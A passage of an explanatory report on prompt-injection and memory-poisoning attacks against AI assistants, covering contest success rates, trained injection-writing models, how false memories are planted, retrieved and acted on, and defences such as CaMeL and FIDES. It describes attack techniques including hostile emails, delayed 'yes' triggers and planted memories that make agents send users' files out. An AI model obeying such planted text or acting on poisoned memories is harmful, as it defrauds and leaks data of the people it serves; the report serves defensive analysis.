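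In larger and more independent tests, attackers succeed more often. In late 2025 the company Gray Swan ran a public contest sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Dziemian and colleagues report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. To succeed, an attack usually had to cause the harm and leave no sign of it in the assistant's final answer. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit for attacks of this kind, because contestants could see the whole conversation before writing the attack and knew exactly which tool call they needed, advantages a real attacker rarely has. Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times, most recently in August 2026, and a three-week bounty now covers complete agent products, according to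 *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

The most worrying recent result comes from *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers at two American universities trained a small language model to write injections against progressively tougher targets. They tested it on 560 cases covering shopping, programming and daily life. Two earlier automated methods had never succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra. The new one succeeded in 18.3% of single attempts, and at least one of ten attempts succeeded in 45.0% of cases. Against GPT-5.6-Luna, the ten-attempt figure was 93.8%. The attacking model also succeeded in 47.3% of cases against GPT-6-Luna, which it had never been trained against.

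Yin and colleagues attacked models in a benchmark, without all the filters of a finished product. Even so, anyone who had tested GPT-5.6-Terra with only the two earlier methods would have reported a success rate of zero, and the model would have been just as vulnerable. A buyer can learn from a zero only how a model did against particular attacks on a particular date.

### Why a low rate can still matter

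Suppose that a hostile email succeeds against the bookkeeper's assistant 0.5% of the time, the lowest rate in the Gray Swan contest. If p is that rate and each attempt is independent of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

One hostile email gives the attacker a 0.5% chance of succeeding at least once, 20 give 9.5%, and 200 give 63%. Two hundred emails is about four a week for a year, which is not many for an address that appears on a firm's website. An attacker could also send a single email to each of 10,000 firms and would succeed at about 50 of them.

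The first calculation assumes that attempts are independent, and real attempts often aren't. At a success rate of 18.3% per attempt, ten independent attempts would break 87% of the test cases used by Yin and colleagues, but ten actual attempts broke only 45%. Some combinations of task and attack worked again and again and others hardly ever did, which is probably why repeating an attempt helped the attacker less than the calculation predicts.

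The same average rate can therefore result from very different situations. The 42 successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review could have come from as few as five of the 72 scenarios, if most of those worked all ten times, or from 42 scenarios that worked once each. In the first case, an attacker with ten tries could break 7% of the scenarios, and in the second 58%. Someone who wants to know whether repeated attempts help an attacker needs the results for each scenario.

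The same uncertainty affects a result of zero. If all 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the ten attempts on each scenario tended to succeed or fail together, the test would be closer to 72 independent attempts, and the upper limit would rise to about 4%. Both limits apply only to attacks like the ones tested.

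Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. A person who sees one attempt fail can change the next, and wording that works on one inbox will probably work on thousands of others that use the same assistant. Dziemian and colleagues identified attack strategies that carried over to 21 of the 41 scenarios and to models from several companies. They also found successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the contest, so the contestants did not seem to be running out of ideas.

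### Keeping strangers' text away from the plan

Filters and better-trained models reduce the number of successful attacks, but both depend on a model handling the hostile text correctly. A second group of defences limits what the text can affect when the model is fooled. Narrow permissions provide some of this protection, but an assistant with permission to send email can still leak data in a plausible-looking email, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out.

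CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), builds on Willison's earlier idea of using two models. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how it works. One model sees the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The other reads the untrusted content and extracts values, such as an amount or a date. Ordinary software runs the program and tags each value with its source and who may read it. The planning model never reads the untrusted content, so nothing in that content can add a step to the plan. Injected text can still change a value, and the software checks each value's tag before a tool uses it.

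*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a related system from Microsoft called FIDES, which gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from an untrusted source is untrusted too. The confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. When the assistant combines two pieces of data, only people on both lists may read the result.

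Microsoft's *Information-flow control* has an example in which nobody is attacking. Alex asks an agent to deal with the unanswered emails in his inbox. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who should not see the figures yet, has written to ask about them. Once the agent has read both emails, the software works out who may read its reply:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

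Marco isn't in the result, so the agent can't send him the reply on its own. The software doesn't have to determine whether Marco is malicious or whether the model has misbehaved.

In a simple version of this defense, one untrusted email would taint the whole session and block most actions after it. FIDES avoids some of this by hiding untrusted text from the planning model. The planner sees a placeholder, which it can pass to a tool, or it can ask an isolated model about the text it stands for. It can also restrict the answer to yes or no, which leaves no room for an instruction, though the answer may still be wrong.

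### The invoice email under FIDES

Suppose the bookkeeper types, "If this email is an invoice, prepare the payment." The rules require a trusted account number for every payment, and her firm's supplier list counts as trusted because only staff can edit it.

1. The software fetches the fraudster's email, labels its text as untrusted and gives the planner a placeholder.
2. The planner has the isolated model answer whether the email is an invoice, with only yes or no allowed. The answer is yes. The email may also contain instructions to forward the firm's contracts, but they have no way to reach the planner.
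3. The isolated model extracts the supplier's name, the amount and the new account number. All three remain untrusted.
4. The planner proposes a payment using these values. Before the payment tool runs, the software checks the labels, finds an untrusted account number, and blocks the payment or asks the bookkeeper. If it asks, it can point out that the number came from an outside email.

A well-designed assistant could skip the blocked step by taking the account number from the supplier list. The money would then go to the real supplier, even if the invoice was false.

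The result depends heavily on the rule about account numbers. Costa and colleagues also discuss a looser rule, under which untrusted text may supply the details of an action but must not affect which action the assistant takes. That rule is sensible for sending a summary to a colleague, but here it would let the £4,000 go to the fraudster, because the bookkeeper did ask for a payment and the email supplied only the account number.

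None of this protects her if she asks only for a summary. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as harmless, so the false claim would still reach her.

### The cost in finished tasks

Costa and colleagues measured FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated environments. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o, an assistant without protection fell for 152 injections. With the label checks switched on, none succeeded. The price was a large drop in the share of ordinary tasks that the assistant completed when nobody was attacking:

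| Environment | No protection | Label checks only | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES completed an average of 50% of tasks across the four environments, compared with 84% for an assistant with no protection. The paper's headline figure, that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic assistant, comes from a comparison in which the basic assistant also had the label checks switched on. A stronger model, OpenAI's o1, recovered part of the loss. It raised FIDES's completion rate on the travel tasks from 41% to 68%, apparently because it was better at working with placeholders. Both models are now old, and the loss may be smaller with current ones.

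Even a better model can't recover all of the loss, because some of it comes from checks that are working as intended. Many of the banking tasks tell the assistant to read a file and follow the instructions in it. The bookkeeper makes the same kind of request when she types "deal with this invoice". Software that keeps strangers' text from influencing decisions has to refuse or ask her when the next step depends on what the sender wrote.

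CaMeL also fails to complete some tasks, though the available figures come mostly from people with a competing design. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version on AgentDojo. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but the adapted version completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while the paper's own system completed 59. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL with its checks on completed 18 of 48 runs of banking tasks. The rival system in that paper completed about twice as many, partly by letting the user vouch for a piece of untrusted data, which sacrifices some security.

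A poor setup can make CaMeL look worse than it is. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that the planner must write a program to handle a tool's output before seeing any, so it needs an exact description of the output's format. AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions leave this out, so testers have to add it, but only once for each set of tools. The paper therefore regards this as documentation work rather than a lasting burden.

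These defenses also require more computation. For assistants that operate a computer by looking at its screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) measured a token overhead, relative to an undefended agent, of 1.88 times for a CaMeL-style design and 29.6 times for a FIDES-style one. The FIDES-style design sends the whole history back to the planner at every step.

For now, these defences are available mainly to developers. In May, Microsoft (2026) added FIDES as an experimental feature to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. GitHub's command-line programming assistant also has experimental support for FIDES, though not yet for every tool. Office workers get this protection only if the maker of their assistant has built it in.

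### What still gets through

Even a correct implementation leaves some attacks open. An email can lead the isolated model to produce a false or empty summary, which the assistant will deliver as planned. FIDES also does not stop the assistant's choice of actions from leaking information. If the assistant books a meeting room only when a confidential email contains certain news, anyone who can see the room calendar learns something about the email. Costa and colleagues considered a stricter standard that would prevent this, but it would essentially bar the assistant from taking any action that others can see after reading something private.

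Screens are harder to protect than email. An assistant that clicks through websites has to find the right button in an image, and an attacker may control part of that image. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, a fake cookie banner and an attack through altered pixels both got past a defence in which two models checked each other's reading of the page. The assistant's plan stayed the same, but the attacks could make the assistant click in the wrong place.

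Labels can also be wrong. If the firm marks its shared folder as trusted but a supplier can upload files to it, the software treats the supplier's text as the firm's own. The rules then give no protection against that text, even if the software enforces them perfectly.

### Containment and falling success rates

David C and Willison doubt that training will ever make models safe against prompt injection. Microsoft's engineers advise designers to assume that an attacker can make an agent do anything a user could ask of it. On this view, reducing the success rate of attacks helps, but the system should still be designed the same way.

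Attacks appear to succeed less often than they used to. In the 2025 contest, 0.5% of attempts succeeded against the most resistant model. In July 2026, 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, without any review of the models' actions. These were different tests with different attackers, so the two numbers don't establish a trend. But the earlier automated methods failed completely against GPT-5.6-Terra, which also suggests that newer models resist many familiar attacks. This helps ordinary users, because someone who sends the same email to 10,000 firms will often use old wording, and a model that resists it will protect most of them.

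The results of Yin and colleagues are the best reason not to rely on the model alone. Their attacks went from never succeeding to succeeding in 45% of cases, without any change to the model under attack. A user can accept that risk more easily for a mislabelled email than for a bank transfer. For transfers, it makes sense to have a check that works even after the model has been fooled.

Containment can also fail. Two of the three safeguards that EchoLeak defeated, the link remover and the list of approved sites, were ordinary software that did not rely on a model's judgement. Each had a gap that its designers had overlooked. Microsoft could find and close those gaps, but no one can yet reliably stop a model from following instructions in a well-worded email.

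## How a false memory is planted and acted on later

The attacks described so far did their harm in the same session that the assistant read the hostile text. If the assistant has persistent memory, text it reads once can also affect sessions weeks later. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, demonstrated this on ChatGPT in 2024, soon after OpenAI added memory to it. He had ChatGPT read content that he controlled, and it saved false facts about him, including that he was 102 years old. That September he published a more serious version, which planted an instruction in memory that made the ChatGPT app for Mac send each later conversation to his server. OpenAI closed the route used to send out the data, but hostile text could still write to memory.

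Rehberger showed that memory poisoning could work. In 2026, several research groups measured how often it succeeds, and their results range from almost never to almost always.

### Writing, retrieval and use

The fraudster who emailed the bookkeeper profits from the false memory only if three things happen. The assistant has to store the claim that the supplier has changed banks. A month later, the software has to retrieve that note from everything it has stored. The model then has to act on the note. If any of these steps fails, the payment still goes to the supplier.

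end-to-end success = write rate × retrieval rate given writing × use rate given retrieval

The retrieval rate covers only memories that the assistant stored, and the use rate covers only those that reached the context window. If an assistant stores half of all hostile claims, retrieves 80% of those, and acts on half of what it retrieves, the attack succeeds 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 20% of the time.

Readers need to check which of these rates a headline figure refers to. Dash and colleagues, for example, use "attack success rate" for the write rate alone, so an attack that scores high in their tables may still rarely change what the assistant does.

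### How often models store a false memory

Pulipaka and colleagues measured all three stages with 700 pairs, each made up of a document and a false memory. The documents included news articles, legal filings and computer code. In 500 pairs, the false memory concerned the user's preferences, beliefs or personal details, and would slant later answers. In the other 200, it would change what an agent does, for instance by causing it to send the user's exported files to an outside address.

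The researchers used one language model to propose wordings for the attack and another to study the failures and suggest changes. This produced a reusable template that worked with many documents and false memories. The attacker never saw the victim's stored memories or later requests. The researchers could also reword a false memory to resemble requests the user would probably make later, which makes the assistant more likely to retrieve it.

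They tested six models with model-managed memory, in which the model itself saves entries, and with a separate memory manager. The table lists the write rates.

| Model | Preferences and beliefs: model-managed | Preferences and beliefs: separate manager | Agent actions: model-managed | Agent actions: separate manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
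| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |

The separate manager lowered the write rate for every model. It received the user's request and the assistant's answer but not the document, so the false claim had to appear in the answer before it could be saved. When the researchers replayed the same conversations through five managers, the write rate ranged from 24.3% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 63.8% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The table's figures come from Flash-Lite, so many real systems with a separate manager may have lower write rates.

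An older attack, which hid the false memory in a fake user review, planted preferences in GPT-5.5's memory only 4.2% of the time, compared with 99.8% for the new template. Testing with only the older attack would have made some models seem less vulnerable than they are.

In the agent-action cases where Claude stored nothing, it openly rejected the request or called the content untrustworthy 61% of the time. GPT-5.5 did so in 2% of such cases and otherwise answered the user's question without comment. Ignoring the attack keeps the false claim out of memory, but the user never learns that the document was hostile and may give it to another assistant that stores the claim.

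These rates depend on both the model and its surrounding software. Pulipaka and colleagues reconstructed each company's instructions to its model largely from versions that other people had extracted and published. When they ran GPT-5.5 in setups modelled on Claude and Gemini, its write rate fell. They also took some attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory and tried them on the live products, where 24 of 25 worked on ChatGPT, 24 of 25 on Claude and 22 of 25 on Kimi. These results show that an attack that succeeds in the laboratory usually works on the live product too, but they don't measure how often a hostile document will get through to a Claude user.

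### Related and unrelated requests

The researchers then tested 400 of the false memories in new sessions, without the original documents. Half of the new requests were on a related subject and half were not. They tested agent actions in a simulated environment built with OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. The ranges below cover all six models when a separate language model chose which memories to retrieve.

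| False memory | Later request | Retrieved | Used once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences and beliefs | Related | 90–95% | 42–85% |
| Preferences and beliefs | Unrelated | 3–8% | 0–6% |
| Agent actions | Related | 94–98% | 60–89% |
| Agent actions | Unrelated | 13–18% | 6–17% |

A planted memory related to the user's request looks like the background knowledge that makes an assistant useful, and the model can often follow it while still doing what the user asked. The model usually ignores unrelated memories because following them would interfere with the task.

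The low rates for unrelated requests don't protect the bookkeeper, because the note about her supplier's bank can do harm only when she asks about that supplier or prepares its payment, and those are related requests.

The gap also depends on how the software retrieves memories. Many systems turn each entry into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then return a fixed number of the entries closest to the request, even if none is relevant. With this method, the software retrieved the agent-action memories for 98–99% of unrelated requests, although it returned only five entries from a pool of 40 to 60. Other assistants put every memory into the context window, which makes the retrieval rate 100%. Pulipaka and colleagues describe ChatGPT as working this way.

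Memories intended to steal data were among the hardest to plant, but once they were in the context window, agents acted on them more often than on any other kind. The rates ranged from 44% for Claude to 67% for Gemini, counting both related and unrelated requests. Sending a file somewhere is an ordinary step in office work, and in the later session the agent has little information to help it tell a hostile destination from a normal one.

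### Multiplying the rates

With model-managed memory and related requests, the chance that one hostile document leads to a harmful agent action in one later session is:

GPT-5.5: 0.915 × 0.96 × 0.79 ≈ 0.69

Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0.065 × 0.94 × 0.60 ≈ 0.04

Claude does better than GPT-5.5 almost entirely because it more often refuses to save the false memory. Once the memory is saved, the chance of a harmful action is 76% for GPT-5.5 and 56% for Claude. Claude's refusals would not help much if the false memory got into the store in some other way.

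The rates multiplied here come from different sets of cases, because the researchers measured use by giving each model 100 related memories, whether or not that model would have stored them. They also followed the same cases through all three stages for five of the models, excluding DeepSeek. In that test, end-to-end success for related agent actions ranged from 3.0% for Claude to 66.0% for Kimi, with GPT-5.5 at 65.0%.

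Claude's joint figure is based on only the three memories, out of 100, that it stored. All three were later retrieved and used, for a use rate of 100% instead of 60%. The memories a cautious model stores may be those that look most like genuine preferences, which would also make the model more likely to follow them later. Three cases are too few to confirm this, but they show why a use rate measured on memories the model would have rejected can be misleading.

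The joint calculation for GPT-5.5 has a lower write rate, 79.0% instead of 91.5%, which higher retrieval and use rates partly offset. The restriction to related requests can't explain the whole drop, because the write rate for the unrelated half was also lower, at 85.0%. These results suggest that this kind of attack succeeds about two times in three against GPT-5.5 and a few times in a hundred against Claude.

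Memory also lets the attacker benefit repeatedly from one document. Suppose GPT-5.5 reads one hostile document and the user then has five related sessions. If the rates stay constant and nobody notices, the expected number of harmful uses is 5 × 0.69 ≈ 3.5. For Claude, it is about 0.2.

The harmful uses would come in clusters, because the write happens only once. In 8.5% of cases GPT-5.5 stores nothing and all five sessions are safe. In the rest, each session has a 76% chance of a harmful use, and the user is very unlikely to escape all five. The chance of at least one is:

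0.915 × (1 − 0.24⁵) ≈ 0.91

A harmful use here means the agent carried out or attempted the attacker's action in a simulation. In a real office, a bank's checks or a colleague's phone call to the supplier could still prevent the loss.

### Defences at the moment of writing

Pulipaka and colleagues tried four ways to stop the model from saving false memories. The simplest added a warning to the developer's instructions, telling the model not to follow instructions in documents to save information. The second used a language model to rewrite that warning repeatedly, based on attacks that had succeeded despite it. The third put clear markers around each document and added a reminder that its contents were untrusted. The fourth combined the simple warning with the markers.

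They then let the attacker adapt by repeating the search for a good template, this time taking the defence into account. The table shows write rates for false preferences and beliefs in model-managed memory under the original attack and the adapted one.

| Defence | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple warning | 96.8% → 93.2% | 94.6% → 90.4% | 86.6% → 98.8% | 89.4% → 96.6% |
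| Optimised warning | 0.0% → 2.6% | 1.2% → 15.2% | 6.2% → 64.6% | 0.4% → 25.2% |
| Marked documents | 69.6% → 84.0% | 4.6% → 4.8% | 4.8% → 3.2% | 78.8% → 67.4% |
| Simple warning and marking | 16.0% → 26.4% | 1.8% → 2.6% | 3.4% → 3.0% | 68.2% → 56.4% |

Every defence cut the rate to zero or near zero on Claude and Gemini, except the simple warning on Claude, which left it at 21.0% under the original attack. The other four models followed no common pattern. The optimised warning worked very well on Kimi until the attacker adapted to it, while the markers held up well on Kimi but hardly worked on DeepSeek. A company that changes the model inside its assistant therefore has to retest its defences.

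Neither warning interfered much with ordinary use. Across 840 direct requests to remember something genuine, the models saved a memory 99.9% of the time. None of these requests came with a document, so the test did not show whether an assistant given either warning would still save the dates in an attached contract when a user asked it to.

The researchers also had a separate model scan documents before the assistant read them. The best scanner flagged nearly every poisoned document and no clean ones, and it usually located the hostile passage precisely enough for software to remove it. But the test used 20 fixed templates, and no attacker tried to evade the scanner.

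Dash and colleagues got much worse results from four existing injection detectors. The best, PromptArmor, caught 67.7% of memory attacks and raised false alarms on 1% of harmless inputs. It caught 84% of the attacks that contained an explicit command or a recognisable trigger, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary information. Adapting it to memory attacks did not help.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Pulipaka and colleagues had their scanner look for injected instructions, while many of the attacks in the other test contained none. The fraudster's email is one of the hard cases because "We have changed banks" is a normal message from a supplier, and a detector that reads only the email can't determine that the claim is false.

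Dash and colleagues therefore recommend controls on the memory itself. The software could record where each entry came from, keep claims from outside documents separate from what the user said, and check entries after they are written. With such a record, an assistant could at least tell the bookkeeper that it learned of the new bank account from an email. The paper does not measure how well these controls work.

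### One model in two agents

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a set of 3,240 cases, to test the attacks on OpenClaw and on Hermes, another personal agent. Both agents used the same language model, GPT-OSS-120B, so differences in their results come from how each agent writes and reads its memory.

OpenClaw stored the false memory in 34% of cases on average, and Hermes in 67%. A stored false memory affected a later session 17% of the time in OpenClaw and 65% of the time in Hermes. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and then averaging gives an end-to-end success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes.

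Hermes saves information more readily than OpenClaw and copies it into every new session. In this test, OpenClaw looked up memories only when the agent called a search tool. Hermes also condenses its memory at a low threshold of 2,200 characters, and an attacker can exploit this by repeating a claim in several places so that it seems important enough to keep. This attack stored the false memory 85% of the time in Hermes and 45% in OpenClaw.

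In another type of attack, the hostile text contains an instruction to save a memory only after the user next types a common reply, such as "yes", so the save appears to follow from the user's own words. OpenClaw saved the memory in 68% of these attacks and Hermes in 76%. Rehberger used a similar delay against Google's Gemini in 2025.

For the bookkeeper, the most relevant attack in MPBench is a false statement presented as ordinary information, without any instruction. OpenClaw stored 8.3% of these statements and later acted on 5.9% of those it had stored, or about 0.5% of the total. Hermes stored 64.5% and acted on 42.1% of those, or about 27% of the total. Whether a false statement still affects the next invoice can therefore depend more on the designer's rules for memory than on the fraudster's skill.

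Hermes can also turn a completed task into a reusable procedure, which OpenClaw could not do in this test. When a hostile document added a step to the task, Hermes saved the corrupted procedure in 58% of cases. It may then treat each error-free run as confirmation that the procedure is sound.

Stricter rules can also make an assistant less useful. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) describe an office assistant that starts work when an email arrives and writes each interaction to memory. Later it recalls that a deadline has moved and drafts a message to the right person. An assistant that learned nothing from email would have missed the new deadline, but the feature that records a genuine change also lets a sender plant a false one.

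MPBench used only one model. For email, Slack and web browsing, it also gave the model the hostile text directly, labeled as external, instead of having the agent fetch it. The difference between the two agents is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

### A single email against OpenClaw

OpenClaw does well in MPBench but looks very vulnerable in another test. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a language model, MemGhost, to write hostile emails. They sent each email through a real mail server into an inbox that also contained harmless messages. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent stored the false memory, gave the user no sign of it in its reply, and acted on it when asked a related question in a new session. MemGhost succeeded in 87.5% of 56 test cases against OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and in 71.4% against an agent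 built with Anthropic's Claude Code toolkit and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The attacker gets only one attempt and no feedback, so Zhang and colleagues trained MemGhost beforehand on an imitation agent with its own mailbox and memory files. Another language model scored each practice email on whether it planted the false memory and whether the agent's reply revealed it, and MemGhost learned from the scores.

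An email's score also depended on where the agent stored the memory. Agents like OpenClaw load certain files into every session and search others only when needed. An email earned full marks if the memory went into an always-loaded file, and a fifth of that if it went into searchable storage. A memory in an always-loaded file is certain to be retrieved, so OpenClaw's low rate of memory searches in MPBench no longer protects the user.

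This partly explains why the tests disagree about OpenClaw. The strength of the attacks also differed, since MPBench used fixed types of attack while MemGhost trained against a realistic imitation. The choice of cases also raised MemGhost's success rate. Zhang and colleagues placed each of 200 candidate memories directly in OpenClaw's memory and kept only the 108 that changed its behaviour. This suits a study of how emails deliver a memory, but it removes many failures at the last stage. If the 92 discarded memories would all have failed again, and the test cases are typical of the 108 kept, the success rate over all the candidates would be about 0.54 × 87.5% = 47%.

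The result for Claude also looks far worse than in the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, where only 3% of the agent-action attacks succeeded end to end. But their joint figure for Claude on false preferences and beliefs was 52%, and MemGhost's cases include many false facts and preferences. Claude's low rate for agent actions therefore doesn't reliably indicate how well it resists other false memories, such as a wrong statement about a supplier.

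Zhang and colleagues assume that users do not read the agent's memory files or its record of tool calls, which seems realistic for most people. An agent that checks the inbox on a schedule may not even send a reply that could alert the user. Zhang and colleagues report that MemGhost also worked on other agents, including Hermes, and remained effective against several kinds of defence.

### The effect over dozens of sessions

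The estimate of 3.5 harmful uses assumed that a planted memory works as well in the fifth session as in the first. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such memories last. The researchers had an agent work through series of up to 60 tasks, each in its own session, and added hostile text to one tool result, usually in the first session. The attacker did nothing after that. They compared five memory systems that developers can add to an agent, mainly with the model GPT-5.6 Luna.

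The table covers series in which all the tasks are of one kind, such as banking or office work. The second column gives the write rate for a basic attack. The last two columns give the share of later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted, first for that attack and then for one the researchers optimised against the particular memory system.

| Memory system | Stored | Harmful later tasks: basic attack | Harmful later tasks: optimised attack |
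|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 97.8% | 20.4% | 29.8% |

Four of the five systems stored something from almost every basic attack, but the later harm varied widely. In one run with Graphiti, the researchers found the hostile text stored word for word, but Graphiti's search returned only short facts about how people and things relate to one another, which didn't include the instruction. Judged only by how often it stored something from an attack, Graphiti would have ranked level with A-MEM.

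With the basic attack in MemoryDojo, the agent acted on the hostile text it retrieved about a quarter of the time or less, compared with 60–89% for the related agent actions in *Hidden in Memory*. *Hidden in Memory* used later requests that closely matched the false memory. MemoryDojo used the next tasks in the series, many of which gave the agent no natural occasion to follow the instruction. *Hidden in Memory* is therefore the better guide to what happens when a matching request arrives, while MemoryDojo is the better guide to a typical working week.

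In a harder version that mixed four kinds of work, four of the five systems had a lower share of harmful tasks more than 30 sessions after the attack than in the first ten. Letta's share stayed at about 15%, probably because it shows the model a core memory in every session. Assuming constant rates is therefore too pessimistic for the other four systems and about right for Letta.

Planted memories also produced more hostile memories. When an agent follows a hostile instruction, its record of that session can enter memory, where it looks like evidence that the user wants things done this way. With the optimised attack on A-MEM, 63% of the later sessions that retrieved hostile text retrieved at least one of these records. Deleting the original planted entry would not have removed them.

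### Whether genuine memories offer protection

Many attack tests start with an empty or nearly empty memory, while a person who has used an assistant for a year has a full one. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil and colleagues (2026) studied agents that answer questions about electronic health records. The attacker planted false entries by asking the agent questions instead of sending it a document. The attack succeeded far less often when the memory already contained legitimate entries.

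A result from Pulipaka and colleagues seems to show the opposite, but it covers only the first stage, writing to memory. GPT-5.5's write rate for agent actions, averaged over several attacks and defences, was 23.5% with an empty memory and 23.6% when the memory already held harmless entries.

Yang and colleagues gave each agent a history of about 50 harmless conversations before the mixed tasks began. Four of the five systems still stored the hostile text more than 95% of the time, but retrieval fell from 55.7% to 7.9% of later sessions in Letta and by more than 30 percentage points in A-MEM and Memora. The agent then did what the attacker wanted in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and in none with Letta.

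Genuine memories thus seem to protect mainly by competing with false ones for retrieval. An assistant that loads every memory into the context window therefore benefits less than one that selects among them. Even with selection, the risk remains over a long period. In Memora, 5.3% of tasks were harmful, but they were spread widely enough that 45% of runs contained at least one. Fifty conversations about other things would also do little to stop the assistant from retrieving a false note about one supplier when the bookkeeper asks about that supplier.

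The memory systems with the best recall were also the easiest to exploit. A system that reliably retrieves useful details will also retrieve a well-disguised false one. A-MEM and Memora correctly answered 77% and 75% of the test questions about the harmless history, more than the other three systems, and also had the highest shares of harmful tasks. Dash and colleagues found the same tension when comparing Hermes and OpenClaw.

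### Links that write the request for you

Most attempts that researchers have documented outside the laboratory are less dramatic than stolen conversations. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported in *Manipulating AI memory for profit* that companies were trying to plant recommendations for themselves in people's assistants. The companies' web pages had buttons that offered an AI summary. Clicking one opened the reader's own assistant with a prompt already filled in, which asked for the summary but also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies.

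Unlike a hostile email, these links deliver the company's words to the model as if the user had typed them. Defences that separate the user's request from an attached document don't help, because there is no document. The optimised warning that Pulipaka and colleagues tested even tells the model to follow memory requests that the user typed. To catch a pre-filled request, the assistant's software would have to record that the words came from a link, or ask the user before saving anything from one.

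Microsoft's evidence shows that companies are making these attempts, but not how many readers clicked, how many assistants stored the recommendation, or whether anyone bought a product or took worse advice as a result. The laboratory results make an effect plausible. When Pulipaka and colleagues placed a false preference for a product or brand in the context window, it influenced an average of 41.5% of later answers across the six models, counting both related and unrelated requests. But their users were simulated, and a real person who asks for a comparison of accounting software may check more than one source.

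Such an effect would also be hard to detect. A firm that pays the wrong bank account will hear from its supplier within weeks, but someone whose assistant slightly favours one company's products gets a reasonable-looking answer and has nothing to compare it with. Users can most easily catch the attempt before they send the pre-filled request. The text is often still visible in the box, and a sentence about remembering something stands out in what should be a request for a summary.

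## Setting what the assistant remembers and which permissions last

The bookkeeper's assistant can also make mistakes because of memories that nobody planted. Some of the true things she tells it apply only that day or only at work. Mistakes can also happen if the software loses an instruction she meant to last or keeps one she meant for a single invoice.

### Passing remarks and old facts

Memory software could record a one-time instruction as a lasting preference. If a user types, "Just pay this one, I haven't got time to check it," the software could note that she prefers to pay invoices without checks. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) describes how Mem0, a memory system for developers, uses a language model to extract facts about the user from a conversation. For each fact, the model decides whether to add it, update or delete an existing entry, or leave the memory unchanged. These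 options don't include asking the user how long she meant the instruction to apply.

Rewriting memories later can make this worse. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports tests of "authority collapse", which occurs when software consolidates memories and keeps a claim but drops its source's limits on how the claim may be used. This happened in 48 of the 49 combinations of memory system and model. Labelling each stored memory with its level of authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

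Those tests don't show how often an assistant turns an ordinary remark into a lasting preference. The closest evidence comes from users' complaints in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025). Participants said that assistants remembered things inaccurately, summarised them too heavily and applied them in the wrong context. One participant was sure that the assistant could work out his profession from his questions. These complaints make the problem believable, but they don't measure how often it happens.

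A memory can also be accurate when the software saves it and wrong six months later. Suppose the supplier really does change banks. If the software only adds entries, it keeps both the old and new details and may retrieve either when she asks. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that stores of this kind did worse than no memory once earlier facts had reversed, and that revoking the contradicted entries kept answers accurate.

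Revoking can fail in the bookkeeper's case because the software has to determine which of two conflicting claims is current. If it always accepts the newest, the fraudster's email will replace the supplier's real details. It also can't revoke anything until somebody mentions the change.

### Private facts in the wrong message

Two experiments measured what models do with memories that are true but don't belong in the task. In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) invented ten people with an average of 147 personal facts each and had models write messages for them to landlords, doctors, loan officers and others. The same fact could be necessary in one message and inappropriate in another, since a doctor needs to know about high blood pressure and a financial adviser doesn't. GPT-5 labelled the facts as necessary or inappropriate from the standpoint of people with strict,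 moderate and relaxed views on privacy, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed.

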